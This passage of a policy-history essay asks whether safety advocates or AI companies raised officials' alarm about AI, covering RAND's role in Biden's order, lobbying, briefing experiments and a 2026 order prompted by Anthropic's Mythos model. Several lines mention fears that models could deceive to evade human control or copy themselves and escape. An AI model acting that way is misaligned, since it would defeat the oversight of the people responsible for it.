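Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, blamed RAND for much of it. He wrote to Matheny on 13 September 2024 that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations in Alstott's testimony. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024), on which Cruz was the senior Republican, published the letter. Readers can check the claim by comparing the order with the testimony.

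| What Alstott recommended | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Make owners of large computing clusters (for example, over 10,000 advanced chips) report them, secure them, and check the identity of anyone running a very large computation | Made owners report clusters above 10^20 operations a second. Called for identity checks and reports on foreign customers of cloud providers only. Set no security standard for clusters |
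| Make developers protect powerful models from theft, perhaps starting at 10^26 operations of training | Made developers above 10^26 operations report what protections they had, without requiring any |
| Have independent assessors examine these models before, during and after training, and hold back unsafe ones | Made developers report the results of their own safety tests. Gave nobody the power to hold back a model |
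| Create a safe harbour in which companies and agencies can share safety problems | Included nothing similar in its rules for developers |
| Require sellers of gene synthesis services and machines to know their customers | Told the White House science office to write a framework that encourages sellers to screen customers |
| Require screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | Used the same framework for screening orders. Bound only buyers with federal research money, and set no length |

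Cruz was right about the subjects of five recommendations and apparently wrong about the safe harbour. In substance, the order was much weaker than the testimony. Alstott wanted the government to require security and outside assessment, but the White House mostly asked companies to report what they were doing. Even the rule on clusters, the closest match, had a far higher threshold of 10^20 operations a second. Reaching it took about 50,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, depending on the number format, compared with the 10,000 in Alstott's example.

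The shared figure of 10^26 operations is better evidence of a connection than the shared subjects. Many people in 2023 wanted gene synthesis companies to screen orders, but 10^26 is a specific threshold that nobody had yet reached. The executive order's use of the Defense Production Act also matches the unsigned proposal. A president who wanted licences would have needed a new law or a bolder interpretation of an existing one, which may be why the White House settled for reports.

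However, the testimony did not necessarily come before the drafting of the provisions it matches. Alstott spoke only six weeks before Biden signed the order, when the drafting must have been well advanced. If RAND was already helping the White House, Alstott may have been recommending in public what he and the officials had discussed in private.

### RAND's part in the drafting

Politico reported in December 2023, in an account Cruz summarised, that Alstott and others at RAND gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were especially involved in section 4 of the executive order, which contains the reporting rules. Matheny had told people days before the signing that RAND had helped.

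RAND did not deny it. Its spokesman Jeffrey Hiday said RAND does research on important subjects and shares it with policymakers, DailyAI reported. According to Cruz, a RAND spokesperson also described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz took this as an attempt to play down the work.

In its description, RAND may have conceded the point its critics cared about most. An AI researcher who spoke to Politico, and whom Liberty Nation quoted, considered it technical assistance to help officials write down their own priorities, but an influence operation to be the "initial recommender" of key provisions. If RAND made the first recommendations for the reporting rules, its work was an influence operation by this researcher's standard.

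But the researcher's distinction is about policy, and the dispute here is about who made officials afraid. Suppose a health minister has decided that a pesticide is poisoning people and asks a chemist how to regulate it. The chemist may write the whole policy, and even suggest a ban when the minister had only thought of a warning label. We still wouldn't know who convinced the minister that the pesticide was dangerous.

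By June 2023, Biden's staff were already meeting regularly to develop a strategy on AI. RAND's drafts could have supplied rules for a danger officials already took seriously, turned a vague concern into a specific one about bioweapons, or alarmed people who had been calm. The published evidence supports the first possibility and is compatible with the second. The third would require evidence that a particular official saw little danger before dealing with RAND, and no published account provides it.

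The wording of the order somewhat supports the second possibility. It singles out models that might help amateurs make biological weapons or might evade human control through deception, and it asks developers whether their models could copy themselves. These are typical concerns of the safety network, but developers shared them, and some were already testing for such capabilities, as the unsigned proposal noted. Most of the order's eight guiding principles deal with other subjects, such as workers, civil rights, privacy and competition, and nobody has credited RAND with those.

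Cruz thought the administration was using vague harms as an excuse to control speech and protect established companies, and was not very interested in whether officials had come to fear AI. His letter called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", noted Matheny's seat on the trust that oversees Anthropic, and demanded the names of everyone at RAND who had worked on the order. He also wrote to federal agencies about their use of outside staff, and asked the Justice Department for information on foreign groups that had tried to influence American AI policy, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024).

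Cruz's account does not easily support the rival explanation. In his view, the network and the companies were one interest, and the officials were looking for a pretext, which would not require anyone to be afraid.

### New groups and their lobbyists

The officials RAND advised were often former colleagues of its staff, but newer groups had to introduce themselves. Semafor reported on 20 October 2023 that several well-funded AI think tanks had appeared in Washington in recent months, most with links to effective altruism. One was the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which Daniel Colson launched in August to find political solutions to catastrophic risks from AI. The institute said it had already met with two dozen lawmakers, and newspapers were reporting on its polls.

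Some of the funding came from outside Open Philanthropy. Colson's first donors were anonymous people in technology and finance, and Eric Gastfriend, a co-founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said he was funding the group himself. A study of Open Philanthropy's grants alone would miss both sources. Colson and Gastfriend had both been active in effective altruism, however, so they belong to the wider network.

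Individual advocates had started earlier. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* describes one advocate's 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff, held around the time of a federal consultation on AI that closed in June 2023. The advocate found the staff surprisingly open-minded, but warned that the meetings were hard to assess because staff have to be polite to visitors and would not say if a meeting had given them a worse impression of AI safety. The same caution applies to almost every advocate's report of a good meeting.

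Registered lobbying came last. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the one-sentence statement on extinction in May, registered its first federal lobbyist shortly before Semafor's article. The Center for AI Policy, another new group, also began lobbying late in 2023. Politico later reported that each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of the year.

By then Romney had said he was frightened, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed licences, and the executive order was either nearly finished or already signed. The groups' registered lobbyists are therefore very unlikely to have started the alarm in Washington, though the meetings and testimony earlier in the year could have.

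The lobbying was also tiny by Washington's standards. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* counted 3,410 pairings of a client with a lobbyist on AI in federal disclosures for 2023, up from 1,552 the year before. Someone who worked for two clients counted twice, so the number of individual lobbyists was lower, at 2,136. Corporate interests accounted for 85% of the total, and Microsoft alone had 60 lobbyists.

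These numbers, often a reason to doubt that the safety groups mattered, are less decisive than they look. Public Citizen counted lobbying on driverless cars and facial recognition as well as on advanced models, and technology companies hired only about a fifth of the lobbyists. The second-largest client was Intuit, which sells tax software. Its 64 lobbyists presumably said little about human extinction, and lobbying for lighter rules on tax software does not compete with warnings that AI might kill everyone.

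The count therefore measures how many people tried to influence AI policy, but not how many tried to make officials more or less afraid. On catastrophic risk, the safety groups may have had little competition, apart from the chief executives who were giving similar warnings.

Where the groups and the companies wanted opposite things, having more lobbyists probably helped the companies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #35* reported a remark by Christopher Padilla, IBM's chief lobbyist, that IBM's people had outmanoeuvred the AI safety lobby, which he said had fewer ties in the capital and knew less about how Washington worked. Padilla had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Center for AI Safety was willing to repeat the remark in its own newsletter, and Congress had passed none of the licensing schemes.

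### Advisers and briefings in Britain

In London the network had more direct access to officials, because the government gave some of the network's members official roles. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak's government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead a new £100 million taskforce on advanced AI. Two months earlier Hogarth had published an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI".

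The taskforce's advisory board included Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit with ties to effective altruism. The taskforce's early partners included that center's testing team and the Center for AI Safety. Laurie Clarke's account of Sunak's AI policy, published in Politico that September, focused on such connections.

These people were certainly present, and several had publicly warned of extinction, but the order of events weakens the case that they alarmed Sunak. He met the heads of the three developers at Downing Street in May, before Hogarth started. The government probably already thought God-like AI was worth worrying about when it chose Hogarth, who had written an essay on the subject, to run its taskforce. Once in place, Hogarth and Christiano may well have kept ministers worried and told them which dangers to test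 for. The board also included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, so ministers did not hear only from the safety network.

Campaigners took longer to reach ordinary members of parliament. ControlAI, a London group that wants strict limits on the most powerful systems, works mainly by briefing politicians. In its brief for British politicians, the group asks for licences so that only developers who meet safety requirements can go ahead. The American version proposes three tiers of licence, the first of which applies to training runs above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order.

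ControlAI treats support for its campaign as a measure of success. One of its policy advisers reported briefing more than 70 politicians in Westminster and the devolved legislatures between late 2024 and May 2025. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI.

The figures don't show whether most of these politicians were unconcerned before ControlAI met them, which would be impressive evidence of persuasion. Nobody measured their opinions beforehand or compared them with similar politicians whom ControlAI had not yet met. As with the fellows, selection is a problem, because worried politicians are more likely to accept a meeting. Some supporters may also have signed without any briefing. A backbencher risks very little by signing, and someone who cares mainly about deepfakes or jobs could support a call for binding rules without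 thinking that extinction is near.

The campaign's briefings began about a year after the Bletchley Park summit, so they cannot explain why Sunak was worried in 2023, though they are evidence about whether such contact can work.

### Money for elections

By 2026 safety advocates had moved from briefing politicians to helping elect them. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, was by then leading Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Gastfriend had funded himself in 2023. In November 2025 Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, announced a plan to raise $50 million to support candidates who favoured AI safeguards. They would spend it through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Anthropic gave $20 million to their organisation, Public First Action, in February 2026.

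Their main opponent, the super PAC Leading the Future, had more money. It raised $125 million in 2025, with money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to oppose candidates who wanted strict rules. With this much money on both sides, candidates have reasons to sound alarmed or relaxed about AI regardless of what they believe. Public statements from 2026 are therefore a poorer guide to officials' real fears than Romney's or Rounds's remarks in 2023.

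## Experiments on whether staff and briefings change lawmakers' positions

The third premise of the rival explanation is that contact with advisers changes officials' minds about how dangerous AI is. No experiment appears to have tested this directly. The best evidence comes from political scientists who briefed American legislators on other subjects, mainly veterans' benefits and college funding, and then checked what the legislators did.

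### Why random assignment solves the selection problem

Comparing offices that have an AI fellow with offices that don't is subject to selection bias, because an office may have been worried about AI before the fellow arrived. Researchers can adjust for party, age and committee, but nobody knows every factor that makes an office want an AI specialist.

Random assignment avoids this problem. If a coin toss decides which legislators get a briefing, worried and unworried legislators are equally likely to get one. With enough legislators, the two groups will be roughly alike in every respect, including those nobody measured. If the groups' later behavior differs by more than chance would produce, the briefing caused the difference.

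### Fifteen minutes with an intern

*Legislating while Learning* (2018), by the political scientist Adam Zelizer, describes an experiment of this kind in an unnamed Southern state legislature. Zelizer said on the Niskanen Center podcast *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022) that he ran the experiment as a doctoral student while working as an unpaid intern for the legislature's bipartisan Veterans Caucus.

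In 2015 Zelizer prepared one-page reports on 16 bills about veterans. For each of 76 legislators, about three quarters of the lower house, he picked four bills at random and explained them in a private meeting of about 15 minutes. He covered the problem each bill addressed, how it would change the law and what it would cost. He told the legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills, and he did not discuss what other politicians or interest groups wanted.

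Each legislator was briefed on four bills but not the other 12, so Zelizer could compare each legislator's support for the two sets. A member who supports anything that helps veterans would be just as keen on the other 12 bills, so that general support would not be mistaken for an effect of the briefings.

Zelizer measured support mainly by cosponsorship, which means publicly adding one's name to a colleague's bill. The 76 legislators and 16 bills made 1,216 pairs. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he had briefed them on, compared with 8.1% of the others, an increase of 5.4 percentage points, or more than 60%. The standard error was 2.2 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 point to nearly 10. Briefing 20 legislators on a bill won it about one extra cosponsor.

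The legislators in Zelizer's experiment probably learned something from the meetings, rather than just being reminded that the bills existed. The effect was about as large for bills that reached the floor, which every member would have heard of, as for bills that died in committee.

One of the 16 bills had a drafting error bad enough to provoke opposition from powerful lobbyists, and Zelizer criticized the bill in his briefings. Among legislators he had not briefed on it, 78% cosponsored it and 93% voted for it. Among those he had briefed, cosponsorship was 16 points lower and support in the vote about 17 points lower. The standard errors were large, about 12 and 9 points, and Zelizer warned that he had singled out this bill after the fact.

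Still, of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a warning. The sponsor had removed the error before the vote, so if the effect is real, some legislators stayed wary of a problem that no longer existed.

The briefings worked best on legislators who had often cosponsored other bills by the same sponsor, and had almost no effect on those who seldom had. Zelizer treated this pattern cautiously because he could not randomise which legislators were sympathetic to which sponsors. When he measured sympathy using only the previous session's records, the pattern was too weak to distinguish from chance.

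If the same is true of AI, the offices most eager to have a fellow are also the easiest for a fellow to persuade, so selection and persuasion would both occur in the same office. Martin Heinrich was interested in AI long before his fellow arrived, so the fellow did not create that interest but could still have strengthened it.

### How positions spread between colleagues

Few AI fellows worked in Congress in 2023, so their influence depends partly on whether the lawmakers they advised influenced others. Zelizer could study influence between lawmakers because most members of the Southern legislature shared suites of two or three offices, usually with friends. Their assistants sat together in a common room, where Zelizer also had a desk.

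He ran another experiment in 2016 with 81 legislators and another 16 bills, and randomly assigned the briefings so that no two officemates were briefed on the same bill. He could then compare legislators he hadn't briefed on a bill but whose officemate had been briefed on it with those where neither had been.

Across both years, which covered 2,080 legislator-bill pairs, a briefing raised the legislator's own cosponsorship by 4.5 points (standard error 1.9) and an unbriefed officemate's by 3.5 points (standard error 1.6). Zelizer later published the work as a journal article, *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* The effect on officemates was about 80% of the direct effect, but that ratio is very uncertain because both estimates are imprecise. On the Niskanen Center's podcast, he put it at about 60%.

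Cosponsorship rose by 11.8 points among legislators who got a briefing and also had a briefed officemate, more than the two separate effects combined. Hearing about a bill from two people may persuade legislators more than hearing twice as much about it from one.

Legislators copied their briefed officemates late in the session and only on some bills. This copying raised cosponsorship by 8.6 points on bills that reached the floor and by almost nothing on bills that failed in committee. Zelizer gave his briefings between weeks five and eight of a session that lasted about 14 weeks. He wrote in a summary for the London School of Economics that the legislators he met began signing bills around week eight or nine, but their officemates did not follow until week ten or even twelve. Legislators seem to look to a colleague when they have to take a position soon. Senators in 2023 were nowhere near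 a vote on licences for advanced AI, so they may have had little reason to copy each other's views on the issue.

Some non-experimental evidence also suggests that members of Congress copy their colleagues' votes. Christian Fong, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, studied members who joined a committee in the middle of a term. After a member joined, colleagues who had often cosponsored that member's bills voted with them about four more times per session on the committee's subjects. Fong told the Niskanen Center that such cues from colleagues might decide between 5% and 30% of all recorded votes.

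All three of Chuck Schumer's lieutenants on AI had a Horizon fellow, and this makes that fact more important. If a fellow persuaded one of them, other senators might have gone along. But Fong studied votes, and a senator can follow a colleague's vote on AI without sharing the colleague's fears.

### Staff, advocates and lobbyists

Zelizer's 2016 experiment had a second briefer, an advocate and disabled veteran who led his own veterans' group and interviewed legislators on public-access television. Legislators were randomly assigned to meet Zelizer, the advocate or neither. Both men had the same information about the bills.

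*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) combined this with three experiments in a Northeastern state, where professional lobbyists for colleges sent legislators information about education funding and asked them to tweet their support. The last column below adjusts for differences between the bills.

| Who made the case | Legislators | Sign of support | Without the information | With it | Adjusted effect in points (standard error) |
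|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caucus staffer, in person, 2016 | 81, shared with the advocate | Cosponsoring | 16.3% | 26.7% | +4.0 (3.1) |
| Citizen advocate, in person, 2016 | 81, shared with the staffer | Cosponsoring | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| College lobbyist, by email, 2016 | 210 | Tweeting | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (1.4) |
| Same lobbyist, by email and post, 2017 | 206 | Tweeting | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
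| Head of a college association, by email, 2018 | 196 | Tweeting | 0% | 0% | 0.0 (0.0) |

Camp and colleagues concluded that legislators can learn from policy information but are wary of it when it comes from lobbyists. They suggested that nonpartisan staff may be more credible than outside advocates.

This would matter a lot for the dispute about AI, but the evidence for it is weak. The staffer's 10-point lead over the control group was partly luck, because two popular bills came up unusually often in his draw. The adjusted effect of 4 points is not clearly different from zero, and the gap between the staffer and the advocate could easily be chance too. The evidence that staff can persuade legislators comes mostly from the 2015 experiment.

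Zelizer also cautioned that he did not sit in on the advocate's meetings, so he does not know whether the advocate discussed only the bills he was supposed to.

No experiment tested the professional lobbyists against a staffer. The lobbyists worked in a different state from the staffer, on a different subject, and by email rather than in person, and they sought tweets rather than signatures. So few lawmakers tweeted in any group that the experiments could have detected only a large effect.

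The tweet counts are also a poor test of repetition, which one Washington researcher thought explained the success of the AI safety message. Legislators tweeted in one of the 85 cases where the college lobbyist had targeted them on the same item in both years, and in two of the 85 cases where he had not targeted them in either year.

Where lobbying takes place may matter as much as who does it. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by other researchers in which lobbyists won over legislators' staff when they took them to dinner but not when they met them in the capitol. A fellow who has lunch with the same aides for a year may have a similar advantage over a visiting lobbyist.

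### The trial in Congress

In *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues report what they believe was the first experiment on whether outreach can change how Congress uses research. In 2019, they randomly divided 96 congressional offices into two groups. One group got publicly available research materials. The other got help from the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, whose staff asked each office what it wanted to know about child and family policy and arranged meetings with researchers who could help.

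The team also randomised 226 researchers, so half of the experiment tested whether support makes academics better at dealing with Congress. Those in the programme learned more about the lobbying rules and kept up their contact with policymakers, while contact fell among those who got only a standard training course.

About six months later, aides in the offices that had used the service rated research 7% more highly for understanding issues (p = 0.04). They did not rate it more highly for designing policies (p = 0.77) or defending positions they already held (p = 0.36). If the service had no effect, a difference at least as large as the first would arise by chance 4% of the time, and the chance of a p-value that low on at least one of the three questions would be roughly one in nine. The aides also knew they had received free help, so they may have answered favorably out of politeness.

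The legislation is better evidence than the survey answers, which may reflect politeness. The 96 offices introduced 405 bills on children and families in the six months after the programme began, and 108 of them contained language about research, such as a citation or a call for a study. Crowley and colleagues reported that 23% more of the offices with the service introduced such a bill. The two groups had not differed in the six months before the trial, and they remained equally likely to introduce bills on children and families.

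So outsiders can affect what congressional offices write, even in a divided Congress. However, the researchers did not lobby, and the trial did not measure whether any member changed position on an issue. A bill that cites three studies on foster care may reflect a view its sponsor already held.

### An experiment with emails about AI

One experiment concerned AI. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislators, nearly all of those in the United States (*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Some legislators got a story, for example about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others got neutral facts, and a control group got only background on the think tank. All the emails included an invitation to a webinar.

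Legislators who received a story were 30% more likely than the control group to click on the material or to sign up for or attend the webinar. Facts had about the same effect. Legislators in states that had not yet passed any AI laws were especially likely to respond.

Emails about AI could evidently get legislators' attention a year before ChatGPT, when few voters were thinking about the subject. But clicking a link doesn't show that a legislator considered the issue urgent. The emails covered economic competition, geopolitics, ethics and social harm, so the experiment didn't test how legislators would have reacted to a warning about extinction.

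### From veterans' bills to AI fellows

Zelizer's role closely resembled an AI fellow's in some ways. He was a graduate student, not paid by the legislature, who worked for members without expert help. The legislature had abolished its veterans committee some years earlier, and none of its 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans. Max Katz, the fellow in Heinrich's office, had a similar role on a subject that few aides understood.

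Fellows could therefore plausibly change a lawmaker's position on an AI bill. Fellows also have much more time than Zelizer did, and can help write the bill as well as explain it.

The effect is small, however. If a short briefing worked as well in the Senate as it did in the Southern legislature, briefing all 100 senators on a bill would win about five extra cosponsors. That could help the bill, but it would not alarm a calm Senate. Zelizer expects smaller effects in Congress, where members have more staff, and on prominent issues, where members have already heard a lot and face pressure from voters and party leaders. AI became a prominent issue in 2023, so fellows may have had their best chance to shape opinions in 2022, when Open Philanthropy's programme had only two people in the Senate.

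The larger difficulty is that cosponsorship measures support for a bill rather than belief about danger. Zelizer thinks his briefings worked by reducing uncertainty. A legislator who vaguely liked a scholarship bill learned what it did and felt safe signing it. The same process could make a senator less afraid of AI. A senator who had seen a film about killer robots might come away from an hour with an engineer calmer and more willing to sign a modest bill on testing standards. The increase in signatures would look like a success for the safety network even though urgency had gone down.

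It is also unclear how much of the trust in Zelizer would extend to a Horizon fellow. His caucus was bipartisan and took no position on the bills. Horizon claims to be neutral too, so a senator might see a fellow simply as a member of staff. But fellows' links to Open Philanthropy became widely known in October 2023, and a senator who thinks the funder has an agenda may treat the fellow more like an advocate. No experiment has varied what legislators know about who pays a briefer, so the effect of such suspicion on a fellow's persuasiveness is unknown.

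Witnesses and campaigners, such as Jeff Alstott of RAND or the staff of ControlAI, openly recommended policies. If legislators discount what advocates say, these people had less influence than their access suggests. Legislators would discount company lobbyists just as much, so the finding would not favour either explanation of officials' urgency.

The experiments are least informative about the executive branch and about Britain. All the officials studied were legislators or their aides, and most were state legislators voting on bills that had hardly any opposition. Rishi Sunak had a civil service to brief him and could call in the head of Google DeepMind. Joe Biden's advisers on AI included people who had studied the subject for years. A one-page report is valuable to a part-time state representative who lacks information, but a lack of information is a much less convincing explanation for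 a prime minister changing his mind.

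## What AI companies told officials, and what officials did next

The fourth premise of the rival explanation is that the safety network changed officials' minds more than the companies did. To test this, we need to know what company executives told officials and whether the officials were more worried afterwards. In 2023 the heads of the leading developers mostly warned of danger, in 2024 a different group of companies played it down, and in 2026 executives did both within weeks of each other.

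### Sunak's question to three chief executives

On 24 May 2023 Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. They discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", according to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement issued that day. The statement does not record who raised which risk.

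TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a fuller account, based on two people with knowledge of the meeting. After polite talk about the British economy, Sunak surprised his guests by saying he wanted to discuss the risks of AI. He asked why they had signed a declaration that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war, which he found worrying.

The dates do not fit, because the one-sentence statement that matches this description came out on 30 May, six days after the meeting. TIME is clearly describing the May meeting, because it places Sunak's 12 June speech about three weeks later. Either Sunak had seen a copy while the organisers were still collecting signatures, or TIME's sources confused two conversations. An early copy is plausible, since hundreds of people had to read the statement before signing it, but no published evidence shows which explanation is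 correct.

If Sunak did see an early copy, he was worried before he met the executives, which is evidence against the claim that they frightened an unprepared prime minister. But the companies would still deserve some of the credit, since he was asking about their signatures. A politician finds it much harder to ignore a manufacturer that calls its own product dangerous than a campaigner who says the same. If the sources misremembered, we know only that existential threats came up.

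In his June speech to a technology conference, Sunak said that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning of its dangers, including "the most extreme risks of all". This suggests that he found these pioneers persuasive, though the term could also include academics such as Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google in May to speak freely about the dangers. Sunak also announced that the three companies would give his government "early or priority access" to their models.

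British officials then asked the companies for their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network, and the companies refused. The officials dropped the request and privately admitted it had been a mistake. They decided that staying on good terms with the companies mattered more than winning the argument, because their testing depended on voluntary access. The companies' ability to withhold that access gave them leverage that safety advocates lacked.

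Neither account of the May meeting mentions a safety advocate taking part. The network's best-known members in the British government, such as Ian Hogarth, took their posts later. The network's ideas may have reached Sunak earlier, through the declaration, but in the public record the companies had more face-to-face access to him before his tone changed.

### Altman and Amodei in Washington

Vice President Kamala Harris had already met the heads of Google's parent company Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House on 4 May 2023. Joe Biden dropped in and told them that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", so the warning came from the politician, as it had in London. In July seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, including for biological and cyber risks.

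The safety network also had access to the White House. Ben Buchanan was working there on AI, so Biden's staff could have learned about the dangers from someone outside the companies.

Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May. He said his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world, and he proposed an agency that would license the most capable models and test, for example, whether a model could copy itself and escape. Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own "biggest nightmare".

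That exchange gives a rough idea of Blumenthal's views before the summer. He had the developer's warning of extinction in front of him and interpreted it, or chose to present it, as a warning about unemployment. By September he and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, were proposing licences for advanced AI.

On 25 July Amodei gave the subcommittee a more specific warning, testifying that within two or three years AI systems might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. Anthropic had spent about six months studying the problem with biosecurity experts, and Amodei could cite tests of the company's own models.

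Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Stuart Russell testified alongside Amodei. Russell leads Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, one of Open Philanthropy's larger grantees. Blumenthal also had a Horizon fellow by October. If he became more afraid of AI that summer, both the developers and the safety network had been in a position to persuade him.

The order of the warnings doesn't show which group shaped officials' urgency either, because senators heard much the same message from both sides in alternation. Altman proposed licences four months before Blumenthal and Hawley did, but the unsigned licensing proposal from safety advocates dates from around the same spring. Jason Matheny of RAND warned senators about bioweapons in April, before Amodei did, and Jeff Alstott followed in September.

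### IBM and Meta play down the danger

Companies can also make officials less worried, and some tried to from the start. Christina Montgomery, an IBM executive who testified beside Altman in May 2023, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, not the technology itself. By 2024 IBM and Meta were leading a loose lobbying campaign with Nvidia, smaller AI companies, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They argued that AI was more a business opportunity than an existential danger and that strict rules would hand America's lead to China.

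In 2024, Politico credited this campaign with making key lawmakers tone down their rhetoric. Ted Lieu, once "freaked out", now wanted evidence of a specific harm before he would legislate. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the House task force on AI, had been talking to IBM and its allies for months. He called licences "the wrong path" and said his colleagues had become more realistic. He said AI could do serious harm, but not through "an army of evil robots". Senator Todd Young of Indiana said that the more people learned about the models, the more comfortable they were with what the government had already done.

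Obernolte is the weakest of these examples. He has a master's degree in AI, and he had told the New York Times in March 2023 that he spent a surprising amount of time explaining to colleagues that the main dangers would not come from evil robots. He probably already agreed with IBM, so the selection problem applies to the companies' influence too. His report that other members had changed their minds is better evidence of a shift, but it is second-hand.

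Lieu mostly changed his mind about policy, since he still allowed that AI might be worth fearing. Young's remark sounds more like a drop in urgency, but he attributed it to people learning about the models, and Biden's executive order was in force by then. Another year had also passed without an AI catastrophe, which could have calmed even lawmakers who hadn't met with lobbyists.

The safety network had access to some of these people. Young had hosted a Horizon fellow, and the House Science Committee, on which Obernolte sat, had employed one. The network's lobbyists had been registered since late 2023. Despite this access, the lawmakers stopped sounding alarmed. At least in Congress, the network seems to have lost influence once a well-funded group of companies opposed it.

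This does not show that companies created the alarm of 2023. IBM and Meta did not create it, and they had a commercial reason to reduce it. Meta gave its models away and IBM sold AI services to other businesses, so licences for developing or releasing models threatened both. OpenAI and Anthropic pushed in the opposite direction from IBM and Meta, so the companies' effects on officials' urgency partly offset each other.

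### Mythos and the vice president

The Trump administration took office hostile to talk of AI danger. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that too much regulation could kill the industry. On a call fourteen months later with Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk and the heads of Google and Microsoft, Vance himself sounded alarmed. He said new models could launch cyberattacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and that local governments were not equipped to handle such attacks, according to *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, a Wall Street Journal report by Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews (2026).

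Vance's alarm can be traced unusually clearly to a White House briefing on Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find unknown flaws in software. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* also reported that his alarm followed the briefing. Anthropic had judged Mythos too dangerous for general release. It shared the model with the government and 12 partners, mostly so that they could fix their own software before attackers found the flaws, and later gave access to about 40 more companies.

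Amodei also made the case in person. On 17 April he attended a White House meeting that officials called "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Ramkumar and colleagues reported that he discussed Mythos that month with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles. Separately, Bessent warned top banking executives about the risks of Mythos.

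This is better evidence of company influence than anything from 2023, because Vance's earlier position is on record and the model arrived between the two statements. It is still unclear how much Anthropic's persuasion influenced officials beyond the effect of the model's abilities. Security agencies with access to a model can test it themselves, but Anthropic decided when they would see Mythos. A company that holds back its best product also gives officials a strong reason to believe its warning.

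The published accounts do not describe safety groups briefing Vance or Bessent. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, commenting from outside, called the administration's new tone "a promising step in the right direction". On this evidence, a developer brought about the change and the safety network welcomed it. The change was also narrower than the one the network had sought for years, since Vance spoke of hacked hospitals rather than human extinction.

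### The executive order that industry shortened

By May, the White House had drafted an executive order on testing advanced AI models before release. Under the draft, developers could voluntarily give the government access to their models for up to 90 days. The National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence and protects military networks, would decide which models were capable enough to be covered. Anthropic and OpenAI both favoured the arrangement, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

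Trump was due to sign on 21 May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that he called the ceremony off about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already in the air. David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI czar in March but still advised Trump, had phoned him that morning. Sacks reportedly argued that voluntary testing would turn into licensing and slow American companies down.

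Sacks, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg all spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Musk denied influencing the decision and said Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign the order. Semafor reported that the order's opponents also won over officials at the National Economic Council and staff in the vice president's office. If so, some of Vance's aides helped stop a response to the danger he had described in April.

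Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its main visible concession to the critics was to cut the testing period from 90 days to 30. That period now ends when a developer releases the model to selected "trusted partners", which could be some time before the public gets it. The order also bars reading it as a licensing scheme, but this was not a concession, because Frazier and Rozenshtein found the same wording in the leaked draft. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, also described the earlier version as broader.

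The order refers to "new national security considerations" and defines the models it covers by their cyberattack capabilities, but it names no company or model as its reason. The link to Mythos therefore rests on the timing and on reporters' consistent accounts of the negotiations. Officials had disagreed about how far to go. Kevin Hassett, the National Economic Council director, had compared the coming system to the approval of new drugs, and Wiles publicly contradicted him.

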